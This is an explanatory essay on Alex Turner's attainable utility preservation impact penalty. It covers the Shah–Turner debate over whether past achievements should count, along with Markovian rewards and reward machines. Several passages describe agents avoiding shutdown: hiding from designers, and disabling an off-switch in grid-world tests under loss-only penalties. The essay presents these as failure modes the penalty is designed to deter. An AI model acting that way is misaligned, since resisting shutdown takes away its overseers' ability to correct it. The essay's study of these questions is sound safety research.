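# Attainable utility measured from the present: should an agent's past achievements count, and how should its past actions be penalised?

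## Background: penalising an agent for changing what it can achieve

Attainable utility is the highest expected score that an agent could get for a given goal. In 2018 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher then at Oregon State University, proposed penalising an artificial agent whenever it changes its attainable utility for a range of goals, including goals that nobody has asked it to pursue. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from damaging things its designers forgot to mention while it does its job.

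The penalty depends on how we measure ability, and there is more than one way to do that. Suppose an agent does five jumping jacks and then loses the use of its legs. It can't do a sixth, so in the everyday sense it has lost the ability to do jumping jacks, and a penalty on lost abilities should apply. But if its goal was to do exactly five jumping jacks over its whole existence, it has already met that goal, and the injury can't undo that. It is then less clear whether its ability to achieve the goal has fallen, and whether it should be penalised for the injury.

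### Agents, histories and values

An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations, such as a robot or a chess program. At each time step, the agent takes one action and then receives one observation, such as a camera image. The agent's history is the sequence of actions and observations from the start up to some moment, and any stretch of it is a subhistory. One available action is the null action, written ∅, which means doing nothing. A utility function gives a number to a history, higher when the history serves some goal better. For the goal "exactly five jumping jacks", it could give 1 to every history that contains exactly five jumping jacks and 0 to all others.

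An example will help with the other definitions. A robot stands on the stage of a school gymnasium and has to get a parcel down to the floor. It can leap off the stage with the parcel, which takes one step but permanently breaks its legs. It can also lower the parcel on a rope, which takes two steps and causes no damage. Its other options are to do a jumping jack, ring a handbell, or take the null action.

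For many goals, the utility of a history is the sum of the numbers that a reward function R gives to each step. These goals are called additive, and an example is getting one point for every jumping jack. Doing exactly five jumping jacks is a history-dependent goal, because the value of the next one depends on how many the agent has already done.

The state is everything about the present situation that, together with the agent's action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. In the gymnasium, the state is the condition of the robot's legs and the position of the parcel. Researchers also usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is below 1. This keeps the total finite even when the rewards never end, and it makes a reward worth more the earlier it comes.

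With these pieces one can define two values. The state value V is the expected total discounted reward from a state onward if the agent acts optimally. The Q-value is the expected total from taking one particular action now and acting optimally afterwards. If s is the present state, a the action and s′ the state that follows,

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')], \qquad V_R(s) = \max_a Q_R(s,a).$$

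*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a later paper on Turner's penalty, uses "attainable utility" as another name for the state value V.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot gets one point for every jumping jack. With working legs it can do one at every step, so its state value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With broken legs the value is 0. The Q-value of the null action is 9, because the robot earns nothing now and is in a state worth 10 one step later, discounted by 0.9. The Q-value of the leap is 0. If a second reward function gives one point for every ring of the handbell, the leap and the null action both have a Q-value of 9, since the robot does not need its legs to ring a bell.

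### Why anyone wants an impact penalty

The robot's designers gave it a reward of one point for delivering the parcel and didn't include its legs in the reward. Leaping is worth 1 and using the rope is worth 0.9, because using the rope delays delivery by one step, so the robot leaps.

Omissions of this kind are hard to avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room, because its reward concerns only the box. The designers could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things in the room, such as electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about everything else, so an agent that optimises it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain on the task.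 *Be Considerate* (2021) cites a more drastic example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills the customers between it and the counter.

Designers can correct a reward function once they see what it leads to, but Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that the correction may come too late. If a factory robot has broken expensive equipment, a better reward function will not bring the equipment back. *Conservative Agency* therefore treats specification as a repeated process in which the designers supply a reward function, watch the result and supply a better one. In the meantime, the agent should do nothing that would make the corrected goal unachievable.

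An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's score for changing too much, without the designers having to say which changes are bad. Amodei and colleagues argue that such a general penalty could work because side effects are similar across tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for nearly any job) and tend to be harmful on average, since they disturb a state of affairs that people may have arranged to suit themselves. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, also hope that "change little" will be an easier objective to give a machine than the full range of human values. They connect this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle of how to make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and do nothing else. Impact penalties are an attempt to solve the "do nothing else" part. Others propose more modest uses. *Four ways an impact measure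 could help alignment* lists among these a precaution for testing systems that might be dangerous and a limit on early machines built for narrow tasks.

### From changes in the world to changes in ability

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for changes to the world, measured by the distance between the present state and the initial one. They noted that the agent would then resist every change, including natural processes and other people's actions. Comparing the present state with what would have happened under a passive agent avoids this problem but creates others, because it is not always clear what counts as passive. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that carries on.

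Penalising change also requires deciding what counts as a change. A spinning fan is either a constant feature of a room or a perpetual disturbance, depending on how one describes the room. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) summarises a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to measure the divergence between the likely states of the world with the agent and without it. One version, which Naiff and Goel review, relies on a huge list of features, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Somebody has to choose that list, and a purely physical measure would be a bad basis for choosing. Naiff and Goel repeat the example of an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human being would count as trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced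 mass.

Turner took these troubles as a sign that the starting point was wrong. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced his penalty, he describes a dilemma for any measure of effects on the world. An agent penalised for all effects has a reason to stop other people from causing any, while an agent penalised only for its own effects has a reason to get other people to do the damage. He looked instead at what makes an event seem like a big deal to somebody. Intuitively, bad impact reduces our ability to achieve our goals, so impact in general is any change in that ability.

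This penalty gives sensible results in many cases. Making one paperclip leaves an agent able to do nearly everything it could do before, while turning the whole planet into paperclips does not. Turner distinguishes two ways an action can change abilities. It can close off options, which he calls opportunity cost. For example, someone at point C on a line who steps back to B can no longer reach D in one move. An action can also open up options, as when an agent acquires resources or improves its own algorithms and becomes better at almost everything. This is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would find such steps useful.

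The intuition concerns our ability to achieve our goals, but the penalty is based on the agent's ability to achieve goals. Turner makes this substitution openly, arguing that humanity's attainable utility is complicated to work with and that using the agent's own gives better behaviour in practice. *Be Considerate* instead examines how an agent's actions affect the abilities of others. An agent can reduce others' abilities without reducing its own. For example, a robot might break something that its owner needs but the robot has no use for.

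Turner and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are linked. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor, and damaged equipment hinders every product that the equipment could make. If abilities are linked like this, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a handful of goals will tend to preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even if the right one is not among them. They tested this in small grid worlds, including one where the quickest route to the target pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner. An ordinary learning agent took that route, but an agent with the penalty avoided the side effect, even though the goals it had to remain able to achieve were randomly drawn reward functions with no information about crates. The default was thirty such functions, but five were enough. These results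 are good evidence that abilities are linked in a world of a few dozen squares, but weaker evidence that they are linked in a factory.

### The penalty in its simplest form

Turner's method bears the name attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, whose attainable utility the penalty tracks, alongside the goal that the agent is actually set to pursue. In the version of Turner and colleagues each auxiliary goal is a reward function Rᵢ, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

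$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\right|.$$

The penalty for an action is the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of the absolute difference between how well the agent could achieve each goal after the action and how well it could achieve it after the null action, which is doing nothing. The null action therefore has a penalty of zero. It serves here as the baseline for the comparison, but researchers have tried several others.

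For the robot on the stage, with jumping jacks and the handbell as auxiliary goals, the figures are as follows.

| Action | Q-value, jumping jacks | Q-value, handbell | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Lower the parcel (each step) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Leap with the parcel | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Do a jumping jack | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Ring the handbell | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The last two actions are penalised because a Q-value includes the reward for the present step. If an action scores a point for an auxiliary goal, its Q-value for that goal differs by that point from the Q-value of doing nothing.

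The penalty needs a scale because multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a thousand would change its size without changing the goals. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total of the auxiliary Q-values for the null action, here 9 + 9 = 18, and multiply it by λ, which sets how cautious the agent should be. Their default for λ was 0.67. The leap then earns 1 − 0.67 × 9/18, or about 0.67, and the rope still earns 0.9. The robot now uses the rope, as it would for any λ above 0.2, even though the designer never specified that its legs matter.

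The rope incurs no penalty only because neither auxiliary goal involves the parcel. Turner proves in his post that if an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it must also change how well the agent could achieve some other possible goal. But that other goal may not be in the designer's set, and the theorem does not determine how large the penalty would be.

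Because the formula takes an absolute value, it penalises the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the robot has already broken its legs and a mechanic offers, at this step only, to repair them. Accepting raises the Q-value for jumping jacks from 0 to 9, so the penalty is 9, the same as for the leap. This looks perverse, and Turner and colleagues concede that it seems confusing at first, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at the correct goal.

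They penalise gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so its attainable utility is zero for every goal. If the agent predicts that its designers are about to switch it off, the null action leads to shutdown, and hiding from the designers counts as a large gain in ability by comparison. A penalty on losses alone would let the agent hide without penalty. Penalising changes in both directions gives hiding a large penalty, which helps the designers keep their chance to correct the agent. It also discourages the agent from gathering resources or improving itself well beyond what its task requires.

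The choice between penalising only losses and penalising both losses and gains is separate from the choice of what to measure. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares two penalties on the shortfall d against the baseline: max(d, 0), which counts only losses, and |d|, which counts both losses and gains. It applies each to attainable utility and to relative reachability, which measures how easily the agent can still reach various states of the world.

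Turner and colleagues compared two penalties in a grid world where the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. The agent penalised for both gains and losses in what it could achieve left the switch alone, while the agent penalised only for losses disabled it. Both agents looked several steps ahead. Another agent used the one-step formula and failed the test by disabling the switch. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so a one-step comparison shows hardly any difference between disabling it now and waiting.

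The dispute about the five jumping jacks is over which part of the history the utility function should score. Turner's penalty scores only the subhistory that starts at the present, which gives a goal's from-now value. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and others objected that a goal such as "exactly five, ever" makes sense only for the entire history. Scoring the entire history gives the goal's whole-history value.

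## The 2018 definition and the jumping-jack exchange

The Q-values in the robot examples add up rewards one step at a time. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner used a more general definition that works for any utility function on histories. It therefore covers a goal like "exactly five jumping jacks", but it counts only jumping jacks done from the present onward.

### How the formula works

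Write a_t for the action at time t and o_t for the observation that follows it. Everything before time t is h_{<t}, and the subhistory from t to t+m is h_{t:t+m}. The utility u of a history lies between 0 and 1. The agent also has a model p of the world, which gives the probability of each possible observation after a given history and action. The attainable utility of goal u after action a_t is

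$$Q_u(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+m}}\big[u(h_{t:t+m})\big].$$

The expectations, written 𝔼, and the maxima alternate because the agent acts, sees what happens and then acts again. Each expectation averages over the possible next observations, weighted by their probabilities under p given the full history. Each maximum picks the action that is best for u, given what the agent has seen by then. The first action, a_t, has no maximum in front of it because we want to measure that action's effect. The m actions after it are hypothetical. The agent isn't going to pursue u, but the formula gives the score it could expect if it did.

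Suppose the robot on the stage landed badly some time ago and heard a crack in its knee. Its model now gives a jumping jack a 50% chance of success, and a failed attempt would ruin the leg. Take a goal that is worth 1 if the scored stretch contains a completed jumping jack, 0.4 if it contains a ring of the handbell but no completed jumping jack, and 0 otherwise. Let a_t be the null action and m be 2, so the robot has two more actions. If it tries a jumping jack first, it succeeds half the time and scores 1, and when it fails it can still ring the bell and score 0.4. The average is 0.7, and no other plan does better, so the attainable utility is 0.7.

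The crack happened before time t, so it lies outside the stretch that u scores. But the model predicts from the full history, and the crack in that history lowers the result from 1 to 0.7. Any jumping jacks the robot completed before the crack also lie outside the scored stretch and add nothing.

In a note to the definition, Turner writes that scoring only the stretch from t to t+m "mostly separates" attainable utility from what the agent did previously, although the model still uses the full history to make predictions. He compares utility to the dollars he has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars he could get within a year if he acted optimally. Savings may help someone earn those additional dollars, for example by giving them something to invest, but the savings are not counted among them.

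A commenter asked how a utility function defined on full histories could apply to a subhistory. Turner answered that any stretch beginning with an action and ending with an observation is itself a history, so the function already covers it. A stretch from the middle of the robot's existence therefore gets the same utility as it would if the robot's existence had started there.

The penalty also needs a starting time for scoring. Turner's example is a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To find the penalty for walking, the agent compares two courses of action. In one, it opens the door, walks and then waits for one step. In the other, it opens the door and then waits for two steps. It then calculates each auxiliary goal's attainable utility at the end of both. Turner calls this the long-term penalty. He suggests also computing an immediate penalty, which starts the scoring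 one step after the action, and using whichever is larger. The immediate penalty catches effects that fade before the plan ends, such as a temporary self-improvement. Under either penalty, the agent gets no credit for what it did before the scoring started.

When the agent chooses a plan, it scores its own goal differently, over the whole history, and then subtracts the penalties. A robot with the task "exactly five jumping jacks, ever" would therefore do five and stop. The from-now convention affects such a robot only through the penalty. Shah and Turner disagree about what the robot should be penalised for, and both can accept that a robot could have this task.

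### The exchange

Turner published the post on LessWrong, a discussion site where he writes as TurnTrout, and the argument took place in the comments. Shah objected that utility functions on subhistories were "sketchy" because they cannot express the goal of doing X exactly once, ever. He said he and Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, both had this doubt. Turner replied that he strongly disagreed and asked for more arguments.

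Shah then considered the goal of doing X exactly once, on the first time step. The obvious utility function gives 1 if the first action in the history is X and 0 otherwise. Over the full history, the first step permanently determines the utility. On a subhistory, the "first action" is the first action of that stretch, so the attainable utility is 1 whenever the agent can do X at the start of the next stretch, even if it did X long ago. Shah granted that the agent might still choose sensibly if it used the full history to select its actions, but he objected to how attainable utility was calculated.

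Turner did not see a problem, because the calculation is supposed to measure how well the agent could start pursuing the goal from now on, regardless of what has already happened. He asked whether someone who does a lot of jumping jacks and then cripples himself should still count as good at them because of the ones he has already done.

Shah replied that the goal would be to do exactly five jumping jacks over the entire history of the universe. Once the agent has done them, it has achieved the goal, so the penalty for this goal should be zero. But the subhistory used for scoring leaves out those five, so the attainable utility is 1 if the agent can do another five and 0 if it can't. This seemed wrong to Shah.

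Shah wrote that after the fifth jumping jack the utility would be 1 regardless of what the agent did next. That is a slip, because a sixth would reduce it to 0. The attainable utility stays at 1, since an agent pursuing this goal optimally would not do a sixth. Shah's conclusion still holds for the injury, because a robot that can't jump can't do a sixth. It does not hold for every action, because the whole-history value should produce a penalty for doing a sixth.

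Turner also suggested thinking of the imagined agent that maximises each auxiliary goal as an alien. It would make no sense for an alien to take credit for someone else's jumping jacks. He added that, all else equal, we don't generally worry about when an agent is started, even though an agent started later experiences a different stretch of time. He accepted that one could look at it Shah's way, but he thought his own way more sensible for the purpose.

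Shah found the alien picture more reasonable. It mostly convinced him that the point was not worth dwelling on, though he still had "residual feelings of weirdness".

This concession is fairly narrow. Earlier in the discussion, Shah had described two ways to change his mind when a proposal clashed with his intuitions. Turner could argue that the proposal captured the underlying concept in all possible cases, or that the concept wasn't important for what the proposal was meant to achieve. Shah eventually accepted the second argument, but he never said that scoring subhistories captures what it means to be able to achieve a goal.

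### Does the jumping-jack case settle anything?

Turner is right that someone who can no longer jump has lost the ability to do jumping jacks, however many he has done. The case shows that past achievement differs from present ability, but not that the past should never count.

If the goal is to do as many jumping jacks as possible, the whole-history value also falls when the agent is injured, because the earlier jumping jacks add the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Both ways of counting then penalise the injury, so the case gives no reason to prefer one of them. They give different results for Shah's goal, "exactly five, ever", but it is much less obvious that the injured man has lost anything that matters to that goal. He can no longer do five jumping jacks, but he can still keep his lifetime total at five by doing nothing.

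The comparison with dollars has the same limitation. Dollars add up, so it makes sense to ask how many more someone could get. But after someone has done five, one can't sensibly ask how much more "exactly five" he could get, only whether he could do five more, which is a different goal.

### Aliens and starting times

Suppose an alien takes control of a robot at noon, after the robot has done five jumping jacks. The alien gets the robot's legs, its surroundings and its record of past events, which helps with predictions. If the alien wants to do five jumping jacks itself, the robot's five are no use to it. But if it wants this robot to do exactly five in the robot's entire existence, it would see from the record that the robot has already done them, and keep still.

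An alien could also have the second wish. The alien picture leads to Turner's answer only if we assume that each alien starts counting when it arrives. That is the convention the picture was supposed to justify, so the picture is circular as an argument for it.

The picture is still a useful reminder that auxiliary goals test what somebody with different aims could still do from the present situation. The agent isn't pursuing these goals, so it is a little odd to talk about its progress towards them. This view fits Turner and colleagues' later argument about designers who correct a faulty reward function. Such designers would supply the new goal at a particular moment, knowing what had already happened. If they wanted five jumping jacks and already had them, they could ask the robot not to do any more.

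Any whole-history goal can be rewritten in this way. Let h be the history so far and x a possible future. From the utility function u one can define a new function that scores only the future:

$$u_h(x) = u(hx).$$

At the start, "exactly five, ever" becomes "exactly five from now on". After three jumping jacks it becomes "exactly two from now on", and after five, "none from now on". Turner's 2018 proposal used all computable utility functions as auxiliary goals, so it already included these rewritten versions, apart from a special rule about agents that have been switched off. Shah's claim that the goal can't be expressed is therefore too strong, because some function on subhistories expresses it at any given moment, though no single function works throughout. This matters more for a designer who picks a short list of auxiliary goals, because the list would need updating after every jumping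 jack.

Turner's argument about starting times is more convincing for abilities than for goals. Suppose two identical robots stand on identical stages, one switched on at dawn and the other at noon. There is no reason to call the second robot less able because it started later. But if the first has done five jumping jacks and the second has done none, the goal "exactly five in your existence" requires the first to do no more and the second to do five. All else is not equal for this goal, so the argument doesn't apply.

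The starting time can still matter under Turner's own formula. A robot that heard its knee crack would expect trouble with jumping jacks, but a robot with the same damaged knee that started up afterwards might not. Their from-now values could differ because their models are based on different evidence, even though their bodies and surroundings are the same.

The argument works better as a criticism of the whole-history value. When another participant in the discussion appealed to the "whole history", Turner asked what that meant, since designers can start an agent at any time. The participant answered that it meant all the actions and observations the agent had actually experienced. But this makes the value depend on where the agent's record begins. If the robot does five jumping jacks and its owner then wipes its memory and starts it up as a new agent, the count goes back to zero, although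 the robot's legs and the gymnasium haven't changed. Counting over the history of the universe, as Shah proposed, would avoid this. But Turner's utility functions, as he pointed out, are defined only on actions and observations, so they can't take account of events that left no trace in the agent's record.

### Better reasons to start from the present

The 2018 proposal contains two better reasons for the convention than the alien picture, one of which concerns shutdown. The penalty discourages an agent from hiding from its designers because a switched-off agent has an attainable utility of 0 for every goal. Turner ensures this by requiring every utility function to give 0 to an empty history and treating everything after the switch-off as empty.

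This works only because the scoring starts from the present. Suppose the robot has done its five jumping jacks and the designers are coming to switch it off. The from-now value of "exactly five" is 0 if the robot lets them and 1 if it hides, assuming it has time to do another five. The penalty therefore discourages hiding. The whole-history value is 1 in both cases, because the robot's record contains exactly five jumping jacks whether or not it is still running. Hiding then incurs no penalty for this goal. The more of its auxiliary goals an agent had permanently achieved, the less the penalty would discourage hiding. A designer could add a rule that a switched-off agent always scores 0, but this would contradict the idea that it keeps credit for past achievements.

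The other reason concerns very artificial goals. Under Turner's theorem, an action that affects the agent's own goal must also affect some other goal. One reader of TurnTrout's post criticised the proof and pointed out that such a goal is easy to construct by hand. For example, a utility function can give one value to every history in which the agent takes the action now, and another to every history in which it does nothing now. Shah also thought the theorem trivial if utility functions apply to full histories, though he left open whether subhistories made a difference.

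Goals like this would distort a penalty that covers all computable utility functions. If the penalty used whole-history values, even a harmless action would change the attainable utility of some goal just because it differed from doing nothing, so part of the penalty would have nothing to do with the agent's abilities. If the scoring starts after the action, a goal can no longer reward the agent merely for having taken it, and the action affects the penalty only by changing the agent's prospects.

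Turner relies on this when he defends the use of all computable goals. Because the formula scores only what happens after the agent's plan, he expects, but does not prove, that attainable utility will reflect the agent's resources and position. These goals still include what he calls weird utilities, which jump in value after some specific sequence of events. Starting from the present removes only those that depend on events already in the past.

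### Is it still the ability to achieve goals?

The participant who had appealed to the whole history also argued, more generally, that if Turner keeps his convention, he has to stop describing AUP as a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Some ordinary goals depend on what happened earlier, such as winning an online game of Go already in progress against a particular friend.

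Turner answered that the goal is to do five jumping jacks, and that AUP measures the agent's ability to do five jumping jacks. This is a good answer for goals that an agent could start on at any time, but it doesn't really answer Shah, because it leaves out the words "over the course of the entire history of the universe" from Shah's goal.

Another comment on the post proposed a small correction to the formula, replacing u(h_{t:t+m}) with u(h_{1:t+m}). The agent would still look m steps ahead and choose the best actions for u, but u would score everything from the first time step onward, giving the whole-history value. The commenter argued that utility depends on the state of the universe, and that all of an agent's observations are evidence about that state, including those made before time step t.

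Shah wanted the agent to keep credit for what it had already done, whereas the commenter wanted the utility function to have access to earlier evidence about what is true now. One could reject Shah's argument, on the grounds that achievement isn't ability, and still accept the commenter's. Turner's formula uses the earlier evidence, but only to predict future observations. If two situations will produce the same observations from now on, u gives them the same score, even if the agent's earlier observations show that they are different.

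In the post, Turner was confident in the concept of impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, but thought that his formalisation probably didn't capture quite what was wanted. The concept doesn't determine when the scoring should start, so rejecting the from-now convention doesn't mean rejecting the concept. The 2018 penalty is more accurately described as tracking the agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals if it started on them now. For "exactly five, ever", the penalty can apply to an injury that does the goal no harm, making the agent more cautious than necessary. The Go example raises a more serious problem for a safety measure, because there the agent could lose a real ability without any penalty.

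## When the two ways of counting give different penalties

For a large class of goals, the two measures of ability in the exchange between Shah and Turner lead to the same penalty, so it doesn't matter which one a designer chooses.

### Rewards already earned cancel out

Let F be the from-now value of a goal u, which the 2018 formula computes by applying a chain of expectations and maxima to u(h_{t:t+m}). Let W be the whole-history value of u, computed by applying the same chain to u(h_{1:t+m}).

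The penalty for this one goal is |F(a_t) − F(∅)| on the first count and |W(a_t) − W(∅)| on the second.

Now suppose the goal is additive, with a reward r_k at each step k. The utility of the whole history splits into a past part and a future part:

$$u(h_{1:t+m}) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} r_k}_{G} + \sum_{k=t}^{t+m} r_k.$$

The agent has already earned G, and nothing it does from now on can change it. Adding a constant to every outcome raises every average by that constant, and it raises the value of the best option by the same amount. G therefore passes unchanged through all the expectations and maxima, which gives W(a_t) = G + F(a_t). The same G appears if the agent does nothing, so

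$$W_u(a_t) - W_u(\varnothing) = F_u(a_t) - F_u(\varnothing).$$

The two penalties are therefore equal for an additive goal, however much the agent has already achieved, and can differ only for history-dependent goals. This argument requires both sides of the comparison to share the same past. The two sides share a past when the alternative is to do nothing now, but not when the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted.

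*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step for a different purpose. The agent is given a running total of its past rewards, called its stock. If the goal is to maximise the expected total, the stock comes out of the maximisation as a constant and the agent can ignore it. If the goal is for the total to pass a threshold or land close to a target, the agent has to take the stock into account, because the value of more reward depends on how much it already has.

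Some details of the penalty can make it depend on the past again. One is the starting time, since Turner's 2018 penalty, unlike F, leaves out any reward that the action itself earns. Another is discounting. If W discounts from the start of the history and F from the present, then W = G + γ^(t−1)F. G still cancels, but the whole-history penalty is γ^(t−1) times the penalty computed from F, so the same injury would incur a smaller penalty the longer the agent had been running. With γ at 0.9, the factor is about 0.59 after five steps.

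The scale can have a similar effect. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a total. If that total used whole-history values, G would remain in the divisor, and an agent with a long record of success would receive a smaller penalty for breaking its legs than a beginner would. Their method also allows the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, and G then cancels in the divisor too.

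### Five jumping jacks done, six steps left

Suppose the robot on the stage has done five jumping jacks and has six steps left before it ceases to exist. It can use this step to do nothing, to leap off the stage and break its legs, or to do a sixth jumping jack. It then has five steps left, enough for five more jumping jacks if its legs work. There is no discounting, and the result of every action is certain.

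| Goal | Value | Null action | Leap | Sixth jumping jack | Penalty for the leap | Penalty for the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per jumping jack | From-now | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per jumping jack | Whole-history | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Exactly five, ever | From-now | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly five, ever | Whole-history | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At least five, ever | From-now | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
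| At least five, ever | Whole-history | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(One total reaches 1.1, above the 2018 limit of 1 on utilities. A slightly smaller reward per jumping jack would avoid this without changing the pattern.)

For the additive goal, the five jumping jacks already done add 0.5 to every whole-history value but do not change the penalties. For "exactly five", the two values penalise different actions. The from-now value penalises only the leap, because it counts a sixth jumping jack as the first of a new five. The whole-history value penalises only the sixth jumping jack. "At least five" has been permanently achieved, so no action can incur a penalty for it under the whole-history value.

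The whole-history value therefore misses the loss of the robot's legs, while the from-now value misses the one action that ruins the goal. The first omission is easier to fix. If a designer adds the additive goal to the list, the leap gets a penalty of 0.5 with either value. This helps less with the second omission, because the added goal gives the ruinous sixth jumping jack a penalty of only 0.1, the same as any harmless one.

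For "exactly five", both values penalise the leap by 1 and the next jumping jack by 0 while the robot has done fewer than five and still has time for five more. They diverge once it has done the fifth. If it then does a sixth, the whole-history value falls to 0 whatever happens next, so the goal no longer produces any penalty under that value. The from-now value still penalises damage to the legs.

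A longer list of goals can remove the disagreement. Suppose the auxiliary goals are "exactly N" for every N from 0 to 11, each with equal weight. On the whole-history value, a robot that does nothing now can still finish with any total from 5 to 10, while a robot that leaps can only finish with 5. The leap puts five goals out of reach, so the penalty is 5. On the from-now value, the robot could do from 0 to 5 more jumping jacks before the leap and can do none after it, so the penalty is again 5. A sixth jumping jack gets a penalty of 2 on both values, since it puts one total out of reach and brings another within reach.

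With this list, the five jumping jacks already done change only the labels. The loss for "exactly seven" when they count is the loss for "exactly two" when they don't. Turner's 2018 set of all computable utility functions also contains the shifted goals, but the two ways of counting can still give different penalties, because the penalty in *Towards a New Impact Measure* is a weighted sum and a goal and its shifted version may have different weights.

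### Why "exactly five" is not an ordinary reward

Most work on learning agents uses Markovian rewards, which depend only on the present state and action. In the gymnasium, where the state doesn't record how many jumping jacks the robot has done, no Markovian reward can express the goal of doing exactly five.

To see why, suppose the robot leaves the parcel alone, keeps its legs intact and spends each of N steps either jumping or resting. Let a jumping jack earn r and a rest earn q. After n jumping jacks the total is

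$$nr + (N-n)q = Nq + n(r-q).$$

This is a straight line in n, so the best number of jumping jacks is N if r is larger than q and none if r is smaller. No choice of r and q makes five better than both four and six. Nor can any choice express "at least five", which would need a function that jumps at five and is level everywhere else.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such failures extend beyond counting. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible courses of events. For each, they found tasks that no Markovian reward captures.

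One of their examples has two states and two actions. The designer accepts every policy that takes the first action in at least one state, which rules out only the policy that takes the second action in both. If all three acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. The designer can avoid this by giving the first action slightly more reward, but then the acceptable policies no longer count as equally good. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three further classes of task (multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal).

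### Putting the relevant past into the state

The standard fix is to enlarge the state. Besides the robot's legs and the parcel, the state now includes a counter c, the number of jumping jacks the robot has done so far. A reward that depends on c depends on the past, but it is an ordinary reward on the enlarged state.

Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general recipe for goals that concern a total. Let f(c) be the utility of finishing with total c. At each step, pay the agent the change in f:

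$$R = f(c_{\text{new}}) - f(c_{\text{old}}).$$

For "exactly five", f(5) is 1 and every other value of f is 0. The fifth jumping jack then earns 1, a sixth earns −1, and everything else earns nothing. Over a complete undiscounted run, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards sum to f(final total) − f(0). This is 1 if the robot finishes on five and 0 otherwise, as the goal requires. With discounting, the terms would no longer cancel fully. If γ were 0.9, a sixth jumping jack immediately after the fifth would cancel only 0.9 of the point the fifth earned.

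The recipe matches a reward that researchers had already designed for a model of animal behaviour, in which an animal acts to keep some internal quantity near a set point. Hunger is a natural counter of this kind. The value of another meal depends on how many the animal has eaten, but the animal need not remember them because its hunger already reflects them.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also tested the approach in the video game Pong. They trained a single agent that could see its stock, and it could reach various specific scores on request, whereas an ordinary agent would try to score as much as possible. So an agent can pursue exact totals in practice, at least in a simple game with a clear score.

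Other goals depend on the order of events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents these goals with a machine that has a finite number of internal states. The machine moves between states when particular events occur, and its current state determines which reward function applies. In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 if the robot has the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for the same move therefore depends on the past if the robot's state is only its location, but the reward is Markovian if the state also includes the machine's internal state. The task does not change, since every policy earns the same expected return under both descriptions.

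A reward machine for "exactly five" needs seven internal states, one for each count from 0 to 5 and one for "six or more". "At least five" needs only six, because all counts from five upward can share a state. Seven states are far fewer than the number of possible histories. With five available actions, the robot could produce nearly ten million different sequences in its first ten steps. Abel and colleagues mention this growth in the number of histories as a reason to doubt that agents could learn from rewards defined on entire histories. A reward machine avoids the growth by storing only what the goal requires, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes as the amount of memory sufficient to make the reward Markovian again.

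A reward machine has finite memory, which limits how high it can count. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, consider a task in which event A happens N times and event B must then happen N times. A reward machine can handle any fixed N, but no single machine can handle all of them. A reward machine therefore can't represent "Ring the bell as many times as you have done jumping jacks" unless someone sets an upper limit. Some researchers add unbounded counters for such goals, but the enlarged state space then grows with the highest values the counters can reach (*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

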